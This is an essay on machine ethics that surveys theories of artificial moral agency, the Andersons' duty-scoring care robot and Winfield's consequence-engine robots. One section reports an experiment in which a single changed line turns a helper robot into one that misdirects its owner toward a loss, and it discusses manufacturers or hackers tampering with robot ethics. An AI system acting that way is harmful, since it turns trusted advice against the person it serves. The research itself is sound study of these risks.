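# Can robots be made into moral agents? The main proposals and what came of them

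## What a moral agent is and what it would take for a robot to be one

Machine ethics studies whether robots and computer programs could make moral decisions, and how people should treat them if they could. Many of its examples come from elderly care, because a robot that helps in someone's home faces small moral problems throughout the day. Suppose such a robot reminds a patient to take a medicine at eight in the evening, and the patient refuses.

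To act rightly when a patient refuses a dose, the robot would have to pick out the relevant facts and weigh them about as well as a decent human carer does. The refusal may be the considered choice of an adult who has every right to make it. It may also come from confusion, or from a side effect nobody has asked about, such as nausea. Missing one dose of a mild painkiller hardly matters, but missing a heart drug might. The robot can remind the patient again in half an hour, ask for a reason, call a relative or a nurse, or let the matter drop. Whatever it does to protect the patient's health is likely to reduce their privacy or independence.

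Now suppose the robot lets the matter drop and the patient is in hospital by morning. A human carer would have to explain the decision and accept blame if the explanation was poor, and would probably feel bad about it. It is not obvious that anyone could hold the robot to account in the same way. It might produce a record of its reasons, but blaming it seems odd, and if nobody can blame the robot, it is unclear whether the blame falls on the manufacturer, the family who installed it, or no one. Acting rightly is different from answering for what one has done, and much of the disagreement about moral robots concerns whether a machine could do one without the other.

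### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent, in the broad sense, is something that performs acts. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, by the philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma, counts people and dogs as agents but not trees, because growing leaves is not an act. On the usual view, behaviour is an act only if a mental state, such as a desire or an intention, causes it. Agents may be natural or manufactured, so the term does not exclude computers.

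A moral agent is something that can act on moral considerations and that others can hold to account for what it does. On most accounts, dogs are not moral agents. An owner may shout at a dog for biting the postman, but few people think the dog has failed in a duty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the patient, the counterpart of the agent, as whoever or whatever the action affects. A moral patient, more narrowly, is something that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A competent adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient. Many people would call a baby or a dog only a moral patient.

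Moral theories disagree about how the class of moral agents relates to the class of moral patients. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, attributes to Kant and many Christian thinkers the view that the classes coincide, and to environmental ethics the view that all agents are patients but some patients are not agents. Neither view allows for an agent that can do wrong but cannot be wronged. Floridi finds a candidate for such an agent only in theology, in something like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but is unaffected by it. A home-care robot with a conscience but no feelings would be a more ordinary candidate. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, describe whether robots can be agents and whether they can be patients as closely related questions, but point out that only some ethical theories make the answer to one depend on the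 answer to the other.

### The standard account

Most of the debate starts from a view of moral agency that philosophers developed for human beings. In Himma's summary, two capacities are necessary and together sufficient for being a moral agent.

One condition of moral agency is the capacity to choose freely. At the least, the agent must be the direct cause of what it does. If somebody injects you with a drug that makes you uncontrollably angry, you have not chosen your resulting behaviour. Coeckelbergh (2009), restating Himma's account in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, adds that free choice takes deliberation, or at least the ability to deliberate, and so some degree of rationality.

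Robots may not meet this condition, because a robot's behaviour may only be its designer's behaviour carried out indirectly. Deborah Johnson, a leading defender of the standard account, has argued that computer systems remain products of human decisions however independently they behave. The usual reply, which Behdadi and Munthe find persuasive, is that people are products too. Parents supply a child's genes and much of its instruction, yet nobody concludes that the child can never act for itself, so a test of independence strict enough to exclude every designed machine would probably exclude people as well.

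The other capacity is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down into several abilities. An agent must have moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp basic principles, for instance that it is wrong to deliberately hurt people who have done nothing to deserve it. It must notice the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at another person's head. And it must apply principles correctly in clear cases, for example by recognizing that a rule against murder forbids setting a person on fire. These are modest demands for an adult. The home-care robot would struggle most with noticing the relevant facts, because they are less obvious when someone refuses a pill than when someone points a loaded gun.

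Himma argues that both capacities require consciousness, meaning that the agent has experiences and there is something it is like to be that agent. Deliberate choice seems to require a conscious mind. Accountability seems to require one too, since praise and censure are rational responses only to a being that can feel such things as pride and shame. Whether consciousness is required remains in dispute. Himma concludes that whether there can be artificial moral agents depends on whether machines can be conscious, and does not declare moral robots impossible.

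### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Engineers can do little with that conclusion, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor offered a classification that lets them start work without one. Moor uses "robot" for software as well as hardware.

Ethical impact agents, the lowest of Moor's categories, are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch counts if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Moor also gives the example of robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as jockeys.

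Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations, usually about safety, built into their design. Examples are cockpit alarms, which warn pilots that the ground or another aircraft is too close, and cash machines, which have to pay out the right sum. Designs can also contain vices, as in Moor's example of a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam. A pill dispenser in the patient's home that never releases a double dose would be an implicit ethical agent, because its design makes it do the right thing without any moral reasoning.

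An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles, works out what they imply for its situation, and finds a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Moor describes such a machine as acting *from* ethics, whereas the dispenser only acts in accordance with it. In 2009 the available examples were fictional, and Moor used the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before acting: a robot must not injure a human or through inaction allow one to come to harm, it must obey orders, and it must protect itself. Earlier laws take priority over later ones. Moor thought the laws were poor ethics. A robot assistant that took the first one seriously would keep interfering in its owner's plans, since most plans carry some risk, and it might not accept its owner's refusal to take medicine.

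Full ethical agents also make ethical judgments and can often justify them. In addition, they have the features that people normally attribute to one another: consciousness, free will, and intentionality, which is the capacity to have thoughts about something. Normal adult humans are the model for this category.

Moor recommends that robot ethics aim at explicit agents, because full agency might never be achieved and to stop at implicit agents is "to be content with too little". He suggests that a robot may not need consciousness to act ethically, just as a chess program plays well without any awareness of the game because it receives the right information and processes it properly. One common view is that people need free will to overcome temptation and self-interest, but Moor replies that engineers could build a robot without the temptations.

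The chess comparison helps with acting rightly but is weaker on answerability. Moor more or less concedes this when he says that if an explicit agent misbehaves, people can call it the cause and then repair or reprogram it, as they would any faulty machine. He worries most about a practical problem, that computers lack the common sense that moral judgment constantly draws on.

Moor would judge a robot's ethical competence empirically, one area of decisions at a time, mainly by asking the robot to justify its decisions. Comparing its decisions with those of humans would work less well, because humans disagree so much. Passing would not give the robot the right to decide. Even if it were perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal or medicine, the person would still, with good reason, prefer to choose.

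### A lower threshold

Other philosophers have changed the entry requirements. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set out what they call "mind-less morality", on which a thing can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They ask for three properties:

- Interactivity: the thing responds to its surroundings by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without any outside stimulus.
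- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

Whether something counts as an agent depends on what one chooses to observe, which Floridi calls the level of abstraction. He gives the example of observing things through a video camera for half a minute. At that level, a pendulum moves by itself but reacts to nothing, a postbox reacts but does nothing by itself, and a human being meets all the criteria.

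The noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie described in 1961 shows how much the choice can matter. It has 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it might have to move, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the legal moves. The operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. After a loss, the operator removes the bead for each move the machine made. A draw doubles those beads and a win quadruples them, so good moves become more likely, and after enough games the machine stops losing. Someone who watches a single game sees a machine that reacts and makes its own moves but does not learn. Over a whole tournament it does learn, and so counts as an agent. To someone who looks inside the boxes, the learning is a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, and the machine no longer counts as an agent.

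Floridi accepts that a program can stop being an agent when somebody publishes its code. This seems strange, and a critic might take it as a refutation. But in his view, whether something is an agent always depends on the level at which it is described, and people need to justify their choice of level.

Floridi counts any agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. He argues for this with a hospital case in which two entities, H and W, monitor a patient, make flexible decisions about the patient's surroundings, and revise their procedures according to which treatments worked. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a program. Floridi argues that if you cannot tell which is which from what you have observed, you should accept that both are moral agents. The case will not persuade defenders of the standard account, who think the important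 difference lies in what the observer has left out.

The threshold is low enough that Floridi treats an email filter that learns its user's preferences as an agent whose conduct we can assess. He counts the filter as good as long as it misfiles no more than an agreed percentage of messages. Moor would presumably have placed the same filter among the implicit agents, well below any that reason about ethics.

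The only objection Floridi finds forceful is that this account separates moral agency from responsibility. It makes no sense to scold an email filter, so it seems wrong to call one a moral agent. Floridi replies by distinguishing accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable if it is the source of a good or evil action, and responsible only if it also deserves praise or blame. Parents judge the behaviour of small children long before the children are responsible for it, and a search-and-rescue dog saves lives while playing what is, to the dog, a game. In Floridi's view, artificial agents are likewise accountable without being responsible, and when they cause harm people should re-engineer them, which does not amount to punishment. In ordinary use, though, an accountable person can answer for what happened, which a filter or a rescue dog cannot do, so Floridi's sense of the word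 is much weaker.

Behdadi and Munthe see some merit in the separation, because it lets people treat a machine's bad conduct as more than a technical fault. But if the robot is a moral agent that no one may blame, and its makers could not have predicted what it would learn to do, then nobody seems fairly answerable for the wrong it does. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Floridi still holds designers responsible for what they design. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use Floridi and Sanders's method of levels to ask whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They conclude that the designer remains responsible even when the original intentions can no longer be made out.

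### Three routes to a moral robot

People have tried different ways of giving robots a place in moral life. In the most direct approach, engineers and philosophers take something that moral agents do, such as weighing duties or explaining a decision, and try to get a machine to do it. They need not aim at full moral agency. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, for example, aim at moral competence, the set of capacities that people expect of one another in moral life.

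Another approach is to rethink moral agency rather than change the machine. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek starts from the ways technologies already influence what people do. A speed bump makes drivers slow down, and much else in modern life influences behavior in similar ways, so a person's decision is seldom theirs alone. On this view, moral agency is spread across people and the things they use. The home-care robot would then play a part in the patient's decision about the medicine, even if nobody had programmed ethics into it.

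Coeckelbergh starts instead with how robots appear to people and how people treat them. Nobody can inspect another person's mind for free will or consciousness, and in daily life hardly anyone tries. People trust or blame others based on how they look and behave. Coeckelbergh proposes extending this practice to robots to the degree that they appear to have the relevant capacities, while leaving open what, if anything, goes on inside them. A robot that seemed to the patient to be a moral agent would then bear a corresponding "virtual" responsibility for how it responded to the refusal.

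## Early prototypes: a care robot taught by ethicists and robots that predict harm

In 2009 Moor had to take his examples of explicit ethical agents from fiction. By 2014 researchers had built two robots that at least came close. One was a humanoid that reminded patients to take their medicine, and the other was a small wheeled robot that kept other robots out of a hole. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of no other robots with moral principles of any kind, and most other work in the field was theoretical or ran only in simulation. (Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, had helped to build the wheeled one.)

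### Rules or cases

Anyone who builds such a robot has to decide where its ethics will come from. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen describe two approaches in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). In a top-down design, programmers write a moral theory or a list of rules into the software, which then works out what the theory or rules require in each situation. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns a pattern from many examples of good and bad conduct, somewhat as a child does, without anybody writing down a general rule.

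Top-down designs are hard to make work because they apply short moral theories to complicated situations. For a utilitarian, the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, but consequences go on indefinitely, so a program needs some criterion for when to stop calculating. In a list of rules, the rules can conflict. A rule to protect health and a rule to respect people's choices require opposite actions when a patient refuses a pill. Rules also don't specify which facts are relevant to applying them. Almost any fact might matter, and nobody has found a general way for a program to pick out the ones that do.

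Bottom-up designs avoid writing the rules but make the result hard to predict or explain. Anderson and Anderson (2010) mention two early proposals in *Robot Be Good*. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested that a program could search the web for what people have considered acceptable and derive a statistical answer. A year later, Marcello Guarini suggested training neural networks on existing cases. Guarini's network learned to sort cases of killing and letting die into acceptable and unacceptable, and it gave plausible answers to new cases. Guarini still concluded that principles were needed, partly because people use them to correct their earlier judgments. Such a network also cannot give reasons for its answers, which is a serious defect in a machine that looks after sick people.

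### Scoring the duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, combined the two approaches. They took their general ethical framework from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which binds us unless a weightier one overrides it. People should keep their promises, for example, but should break a trivial promise if that would prevent serious harm. Ross offered no procedure for deciding which duty takes priority, so the Andersons proposed to learn one from cases on which ethicists agree. They think a machine should not make decisions where ethicists disagree.

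Anderson and Anderson's first robot was a Nao, a humanoid about 60 centimetres tall. It could find a patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and email an overseer, usually a doctor. Its duties were to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. The doctor told it in advance when the patient should take the medicine, how much harm missing it could cause, how much benefit the patient could lose, and how soon each could happen. The robot used this information to calculate how far each possible action satisfied or violated each duty, and it recalculated as time passed. It reminded the patient again once a reminder scored better than the other possible actions. It emailed the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to base its actions on an ethical principle.

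The scores are small whole numbers, positive if an action satisfies a duty and negative if it violates one. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give the example of a patient who refuses a dose and will come to harm without it. Notifying the overseer scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and 1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −2), so notifying is two points better on harm and two points worse on autonomy. These differences add up to zero, but an ethicist would not consider the two actions equal, and the program has to learn why.

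### From verdicts to a principle

The Andersons wrote a program called GenEth to do the learning. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes its technique as inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for a logical rule that fits every example it is given. The program starts with no duties and with a principle so general that every action counts as preferable to every other. An ethicist then enters cases one at a time and says which action is better in each and why. A second paper by the Andersons, titled *GENETH*, applies the program to the case of the refused medicine.

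In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the drug, and the ethicist decides that the robot should notify. The program infers a duty to minimise harm and scores notifying at 1 and not notifying at −1, a difference of 2. It then swaps the actions to produce an example of a wrong choice, with a difference of −2, and looks for a threshold that separates right from wrong. A threshold of −2 accepts both examples, but raising it to −1 excludes the wrong one.

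In the second case, the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist decides against notifying. The program's existing features cannot explain this decision, because not notifying is worse for the patient's benefit and no better on any other feature. The program therefore prompts the ethicist for another feature. The ethicist supplies respect for autonomy, which must then be added to the first case as well.

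In the third case the drug would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist wants the robot to notify. But the scores are exactly those of the second case, where the verdict was the opposite. Faced with this contradiction, the ethicist must either change a verdict or find a difference between the cases. The difference is obviously the size of the benefit, so the scale for benefit grows to run from −2 to 2. The scores now look like this, in the order harm, benefit, autonomy:

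| What the patient stands to lose | Notify | Do not notify | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm follows | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | Notify |
| A small benefit | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | Do not notify |
| A large benefit | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | Notify |

From these cases the program arrives at a principle with three clauses. One action is preferable to another if at least one of the following is true:

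- It scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm.
- It scores at least 3 points higher on benefit.
- It scores no more than 1 point lower on harm, no more than 3 points lower on benefit, and no more than 1 point lower on autonomy.

Notifying satisfies the harm clause in the first case and the benefit clause in the third. In the second case, it is only 2 points better on benefit and is 2 points worse on autonomy, so it fails every clause, while not notifying satisfies the last one. The robot therefore leaves the patient alone unless that would lead to harm or the loss of a large benefit.

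The Andersons then added a case in which the patient says nothing when the robot offers a drug of small benefit. This case has the same scores as the one in which the patient refuses such a drug, but the ethicist wants the overseer to be told. The program reports the contradiction, and the ethicist resolves it by adding a duty to maximise interaction. This seems to me the most attractive part of the method.

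 Silence and refusal really are different, and the program made somebody say how.

People still make much of the judgment. The large benefit became a 2 only because the ethicist wanted a different verdict and had to justify it. In use, the robot can apply the principle only if someone has already specified whether a benefit is large or small. For the Nao robot, the doctor does this. The robot is also designed for patients who are competent adults. It does not check why a patient is refusing, so it would miss both confusion and nausea.

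The method does provide an explanation for the robot's actions. If a relative asks why the robot emailed the nurse, the system can point to the clause that applied and the cases that support it. Moor wanted to judge robots mainly by their justifications, and a neural network would have provided little justification for its decisions.

### Testing the principle against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its answers. They put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists and compared the replies with the program's. The questions covered four areas:

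- reminding patients to take medicine
- deciding whether to try again to persuade a patient who has rejected a treatment
- search and rescue
- taking control of a car from its driver

The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. On every question most of them took the program's side.

The result is weaker than it looks because about 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the program, and one of the five ethicists, who agreed with it every time, had worked on the project. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, compared with about half if it had guessed between two actions. So the program captured something that outside ethicists recognised, but only around eleven of the questions were new to it, and all of them came with the relevant facts already picked out.

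The ethicists disagreed most about the patient who rejects a treatment. The Andersons reply that nobody is likely to let a machine make such a sensitive decision. Their reply is a little awkward, because the reminder robot's principle came from that same dilemma. In earlier work, they had trained a program on four of the dilemma's 18 possible cases, found that the resulting principle gave the accepted answer in the other 14, and then used it in the robot. Refusing a pill is usually less serious than refusing a treatment, but the same duties conflict in both.

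### A robot that simulates before it moves

Winfield's robot learned nothing from ethicists. It had one fixed rule, which makes it a top-down design, and the effort went into predicting what would happen. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the predicting part a consequence engine. It is a simulator that contains a model of the robot, its surroundings and anyone else nearby, and it runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. Every half second it goes through the same loop:

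1. It takes in the current position and heading of the robot and of the others, which a tracking system supplies.
2. It simulates each of about 30 possible next moves, looking ten seconds ahead.
3. It scores each outcome for danger, both to the robot and to the others.
4. It applies the ethical rule to the scores and passes the result to the controller, which moves the robot.

The builders explain the rule with a person who is walking towards a hole. A score of 0 means safe and 10 means fatal.

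| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the move least dangerous for the human. In this example, that means moving ahead and to the right and bumping into the human, although two other moves carry no risk to the robot. The builders point out that this rule is close to Asimov's first law, including its ban on allowing harm through inaction.

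In the experiments, another small robot stood in for the human, and the hole was a marked square, 60 centimetres across, that only the ethical robot could detect. On its own, the ethical robot always steered around the hole. When the stand-in headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its route and cut across the stand-in's path, and in every run the stand-in's obstacle avoidance turned it away.

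The builders then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at the same time. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) reports the results of 33 runs. The robot saved one stand-in in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 it saved neither, although it had time to reach one. Videos showed it setting off towards one stand-in, turning almost immediately towards the other, and arriving too late for either, which Winfield calls dithering.

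This happened because the stand-ins were equally far from the hole and the rule gave no reason to prefer one. The robot did better when small chance differences in timing made one of them appear to be in danger first. The engine also started afresh every half second, with no memory of what it had been doing. This helped correct errors in its predictions, but probably made the robot more likely to abandon a rescue halfway.

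Winfield and colleagues deliberately did not add a rule for choosing, because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics, not engineering. That is reasonable if the question is whom to save, but hardly anyone thinks it is better to save nobody. A robot that picked one at random and stuck with its choice would have avoided most of the failures without settling anything controversial.

Winfield makes modest claims for the robot. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, published by Robohub, he classes it as consequentialist, meaning that it judges acts by their results. He considers this approach practical because a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue. He told Elektor, an electronics magazine, that adults can choose whether to behave ethically but his robots cannot.

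If a patient refused medicine, such a robot would simulate reminding the patient again, calling a nurse and doing nothing, and would score the danger to the patient in each case. It would call the nurse if doing so reduced the danger at all. It would ignore the patient's wishes, because its rule compares only danger. The simulation would also be much harder than predicting the movements of the stand-ins, which drove in a more or less straight line, because the robot would need a model of the illness and of how that particular patient responds to repeated reminders.

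In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) built a model of the consequence engine and used model checking, which systematically examines a program's possible behaviours, to verify that the engine chooses actions that keep people out of harm's way whenever it can. This gives stronger assurance than a few dozen runs. But the engine's priorities only rank individuals and then outcomes, and they thought this too simple for many situations in the home, where a person's privacy competes with the need to report a problem.

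### One changed line

Winfield then asked how easily somebody could turn such a robot against the person it was meant to help. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) imagine a robot called Walter that helps its owner in a shell game, where a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Walter can see through the cups and points out the right one. To help, it must predict what its owner will do and know that she would rather not lose money.

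They acted this out with two Nao robots, one of them standing in for the owner. There were two buttons on the floor, and only the helper knew which was correct. About once a second the helper compared five options: do nothing, go to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It predicted where both robots would end up under each option and scored the result for each robot with the formula

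q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the robot's final distance from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 for a robot standing on the wrong button and about 0.92 for one half a metre away. The helper's character depended on a single line of code, which determined whose score it tried to raise:

- The ethical robot maximised the owner's score. It waved her away from the wrong button and otherwise left her alone.
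- The competitive robot maximised its own score. It went straight for the correct button, whatever she was doing, and sometimes blocked her way.
- The aggressive robot maximised the owner's score with a minus sign in front. It directed her to the wrong button when she was heading for the right one, and did nothing when she was already going wrong.

The aggressive robot gained nothing from this. It used the same predictions as the ethical robot, including that she would trust its advice.

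In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still called ethical robots a pragmatic solution to some problems, but concluded that engineering could not prevent their misuse and that law and regulation would have to. In the published version, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) were more pessimistic. They described three ways a robot's ethics could go wrong. A manufacturer might build in subtle bad behaviour for profit, users or engineers might choose bad settings, and hackers might tamper with the rules, perhaps across a whole fleet of driverless cars. Fixed settings would help with careless users, and encryption would make hacking harder, but they doubted that it would stop a determined attacker. They concluded that even with strong governance, the risks raise "serious doubts over the wisdom" of putting ethical decision making into safety-critical robots.

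The experiment supports part of this by showing that the ability to protect someone can also be used to harm them, which Vanderelst and Winfield admit is hardly surprising. The same is true of the Andersons' robot, which ranks its actions from best to worst and would become dangerous if somebody reversed the order. It is less clear that explicit ethical rules make a robot more dangerous than it would be without them. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk in order to avoid them, and an attacker could misuse that prediction even if the car had no ethical rules. Vanderelst and Winfield answer that ethical rules make an attack easier because they concentrate a robot's behaviour in a few lines of code. That is plausible, but they did not compare ethical robots with ordinary ones, and their experiment did not require anyone to break into a robot.

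### What later work kept

Neither the Andersons nor Winfield called their prototypes full moral agents. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons write that their machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible. They consider this an advantage because they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its bad conduct. In the same article, Winfield treats his robots as scientific experiments on whether a computer can model moral behaviour, and is sceptical about using them in the real world. But he holds that an ethical agent must be able to predict the consequences of its own and others' actions.

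The Andersons extended their method. Slides by Anderson and Anderson (2017) show a care robot with seven duties, including keeping its commitments, staying ready for use and preventing the patient from lying still too long. The robot registers events such as a refused medicine, and chooses between charging its battery, reminding, engaging the patient, warning, notifying and looking for a task. In one example it picks the reminder, the only action at that moment that honours a commitment. In the same example, notifying the overseer would violate autonomy twice as badly as a warning would. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) ran the approach in simulation and on a real robot for elderly care.

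Some later robots learn norms from a community, and robots that run on language models can follow rules in ordinary language, so neither kind needs a panel of ethicists to score cases. *Machine Ethics in Care* discusses making a care robot the moral avatar of its user, so that it would act on that person's values. Such a robot might respond differently to two patients who refused the same pill, whereas the Andersons' Nao would do so only if the doctor had entered different numbers for them.

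*Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) describes ElliQ, a tabletop robot that looks like a desk lamp and is already used in people's homes. It keeps track of its user's medications and can notify a caregiver if the user is unwell. It cannot access the user's financial data, even if the user asks it to.

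## Verbeek's ultrasound scanner: moral agency shared between people and technology

The Andersons and Winfield tried to put ethics into machines, but Verbeek's main example of technology's part in moral decisions is a machine with no built-in ethics, the ultrasound scanner that doctors and midwives use during pregnancy. The scanner doesn't weigh duties or predict consequences, so Moor would probably have classed it as an ethical impact agent, like the digital watch. Verbeek thinks that besides having good or bad effects, the scanner helps determine which decisions the parents face.

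### What a scan changes

Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, describes the two routine scans that couples in the Netherlands could have at the time. The first, between the 10th and 12th week, established the age of the fetus and estimated the risk of Down's syndrome, based on the thickness of the fold at the back of the neck and usually a blood test. The second, at 20 weeks, checked the whole body for defects, from heart conditions to a harelip. One reason for the timing was that Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the 24th week.

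Verbeek concludes that an ultrasound scan presents the fetus as a person, separate from the woman carrying it. By his figures, a fetus of 11 weeks is 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn baby. The mother's body is missing from the image, so the fetus seems to float in empty space. Parents who learn the sex can start using a name, and many keep the print as the baby's first picture.

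The scan also presents the fetus as a patient. Software measures its body, and the parents get to know it partly as a set of risks. A defect they would once have discovered at birth becomes something they could have prevented. The mother loses her privileged knowledge of the fetus to the professionals. Fathers tend to feel more involved, and employers give them time off more readily for a scan than for a visit to the midwife. Other people may come to see the womb as a possibly dangerous environment and the mother's habits as something to monitor.

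For Verbeek, the scan's most important effect is that parents must decide about the life of their unborn child. They can't easily avoid this. Where almost everyone has the scan, refusing it is also a decision, and others may call it irresponsible. Couples who only want to know the due date still know that the person doing the scan might see the neck fold, and will find it hard not to study that person's face. The scan can lead to an abortion by revealing a defect, or make one less likely by strengthening the parents' attachment, which is why anti-abortion campaigners use ultrasound images.

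The neck measurement gives only a probability of Down's syndrome. To be certain, parents needed amniocentesis, a test on a sample of the fluid around the fetus. In 2008 Verbeek put the risk of miscarriage from the test at about 1 in 250, which was often higher than the risk of Down's syndrome. He infers that many parents cared more about ruling out Down's syndrome than about the danger of losing a healthy child. Some may have followed the routine or misunderstood the odds, but that would if anything support his view of how much the technology shaped their choice.

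Verbeek gives little evidence about what parents did after scans. He says the 20-week scan appeared to increase abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip, citing a Dutch newspaper. The claim that scans changed what parents had to decide needs less evidence, since most of them would have had nothing to decide without a scan.

### How things shape perception and action

Verbeek calls this influence technological mediation, meaning that a technology shapes what its users perceive and do, and so what they decide. In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek (2006) assembles a vocabulary for it, mostly from other people's work.

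Verbeek bases his account of perception on the work of the American philosopher Don Ihde. In what Ihde calls an embodiment relation, people perceive the world through a device and stop noticing the device, as they do with a pair of glasses. In a hermeneutic relation, the device gives them a representation that they have to interpret, such as the number on a thermometer. The ultrasound scanner creates a hermeneutic relation, because it converts reflected sound into an image that somebody has to read. Ihde adds that mediated perception always amplifies some aspects of reality and reduces others. An infrared photograph of a tree, for example, loses most of what the eye would see but shows whether the tree is healthy. Similarly, an ultrasound scan makes the fetus more prominent and the mother less so.

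To explain how technologies influence action, Verbeek uses Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour's idea of a script, the action that an object prescribes to its user. The script of a speed bump is to slow down, and that of a plastic coffee cup is to throw it away after use. Scripts work physically, so a speed bump slows drivers because it could damage their shock absorbers, whereas a road sign slows them because they understand it.

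Scripts invite some actions and inhibit others. *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (Arzroomchilar and Novotný, 2018) repeats an example about vacuum cleaners in some northern European countries. The tubes are so short that they give men backache, which discourages men from cleaning and reinforces the assumption that women should do it. A person and a thing can also end up doing something unplanned. In Verbeek's example, someone who gets a microwave to prepare meals quickly winds up regularly eating instant meals alone.

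Designers control only part of this, because the same technology can be used in different ways, with different effects in each. Ihde calls this multistability. The telephone and the typewriter, for example, began as aids for people who had trouble hearing or seeing. A technology can also have unexpected effects when it is used as intended. Revolving doors keep out draughts, but they also keep out people in wheelchairs. When energy-saving bulbs became available, people used them to light gardens and house fronts that had previously been dark, which cancelled out the saving.

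### What Verbeek claims and what he does not

Few people would dispute this, but Verbeek's conclusions about moral agency are controversial. In *Morality in Design*, Verbeek (2008) starts from two usual requirements for a moral agent: that it can form intentions and that it has some freedom to carry them out.

Verbeek accepts that artefacts cannot act deliberately, because they are not conscious. But the Latin *intendere* means "to direct", and in that sense a scanner does direct what people see and do. This direction does not come entirely from designers and users. For example, mobile phones led young people to make fewer appointments with one another, which the phones' designers did not intend. Verbeek concludes that the intention behind a decision made after a scan belongs to the parents and the scanner together. He calls this hybrid intentionality, and says that strictly speaking no intentionality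 is purely technological.

Freedom needs a mind, so Verbeek does not attribute it to artefacts. But he points out that people are never free from outside influences. Following the French philosopher Michel Foucault, he redefines freedom as the ability to take a stance towards whatever is shaping you. Parents exercise this freedom when they use a scan only to learn the due date, or when they accept the risk estimate to prepare for a disabled child but decline amniocentesis. They can also refuse all scans, or deliberately choose to have every test. The scanner is part of the situation in which parents exercise this freedom.

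Verbeek illustrates shared agency with the American debate about guns. Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association answers that people kill people. Verbeek attributes agency to the person and the gun together, and insists that this does not reduce human responsibility.

Verbeek claims that moral agency is distributed over people and the technologies they use. He does not claim that a scanner is conscious, can bear responsibility, or is a moral agent in its own right. Selinger's *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory* (2012) introduces a symposium on Verbeek's book *Moralizing Technology*. In his reply to the critics there, Verbeek even says that human beings don't have moral agency on their own either. He also distances himself from Latour, who analyses people and things in the same terms. In *Some Misunderstandings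 About the Moral Significance of Technology* (2014), Verbeek complains that readers keep confusing the claim that technologies are involved in moral agency with the claim that they are moral agents.

Verbeek is partly to blame for the confusion, because *Morality in Design* lists "the agency of the artifact" next to the agency of the user and the designer. It is hard not to read this as agency that the artefact has on its own.

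### Advice for designers

If products influence people whether or not anyone intends it, designers have to consider that influence as well as whether a product works and is safe. At the least, Verbeek wants them to look for undesirable effects, such as a door shutting out wheelchair users. They can also build in influences they consider good, which the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis had called for under the name "moralization of technology". For example, instead of telling people not to shower for too long, one can install a shower head that saves water.

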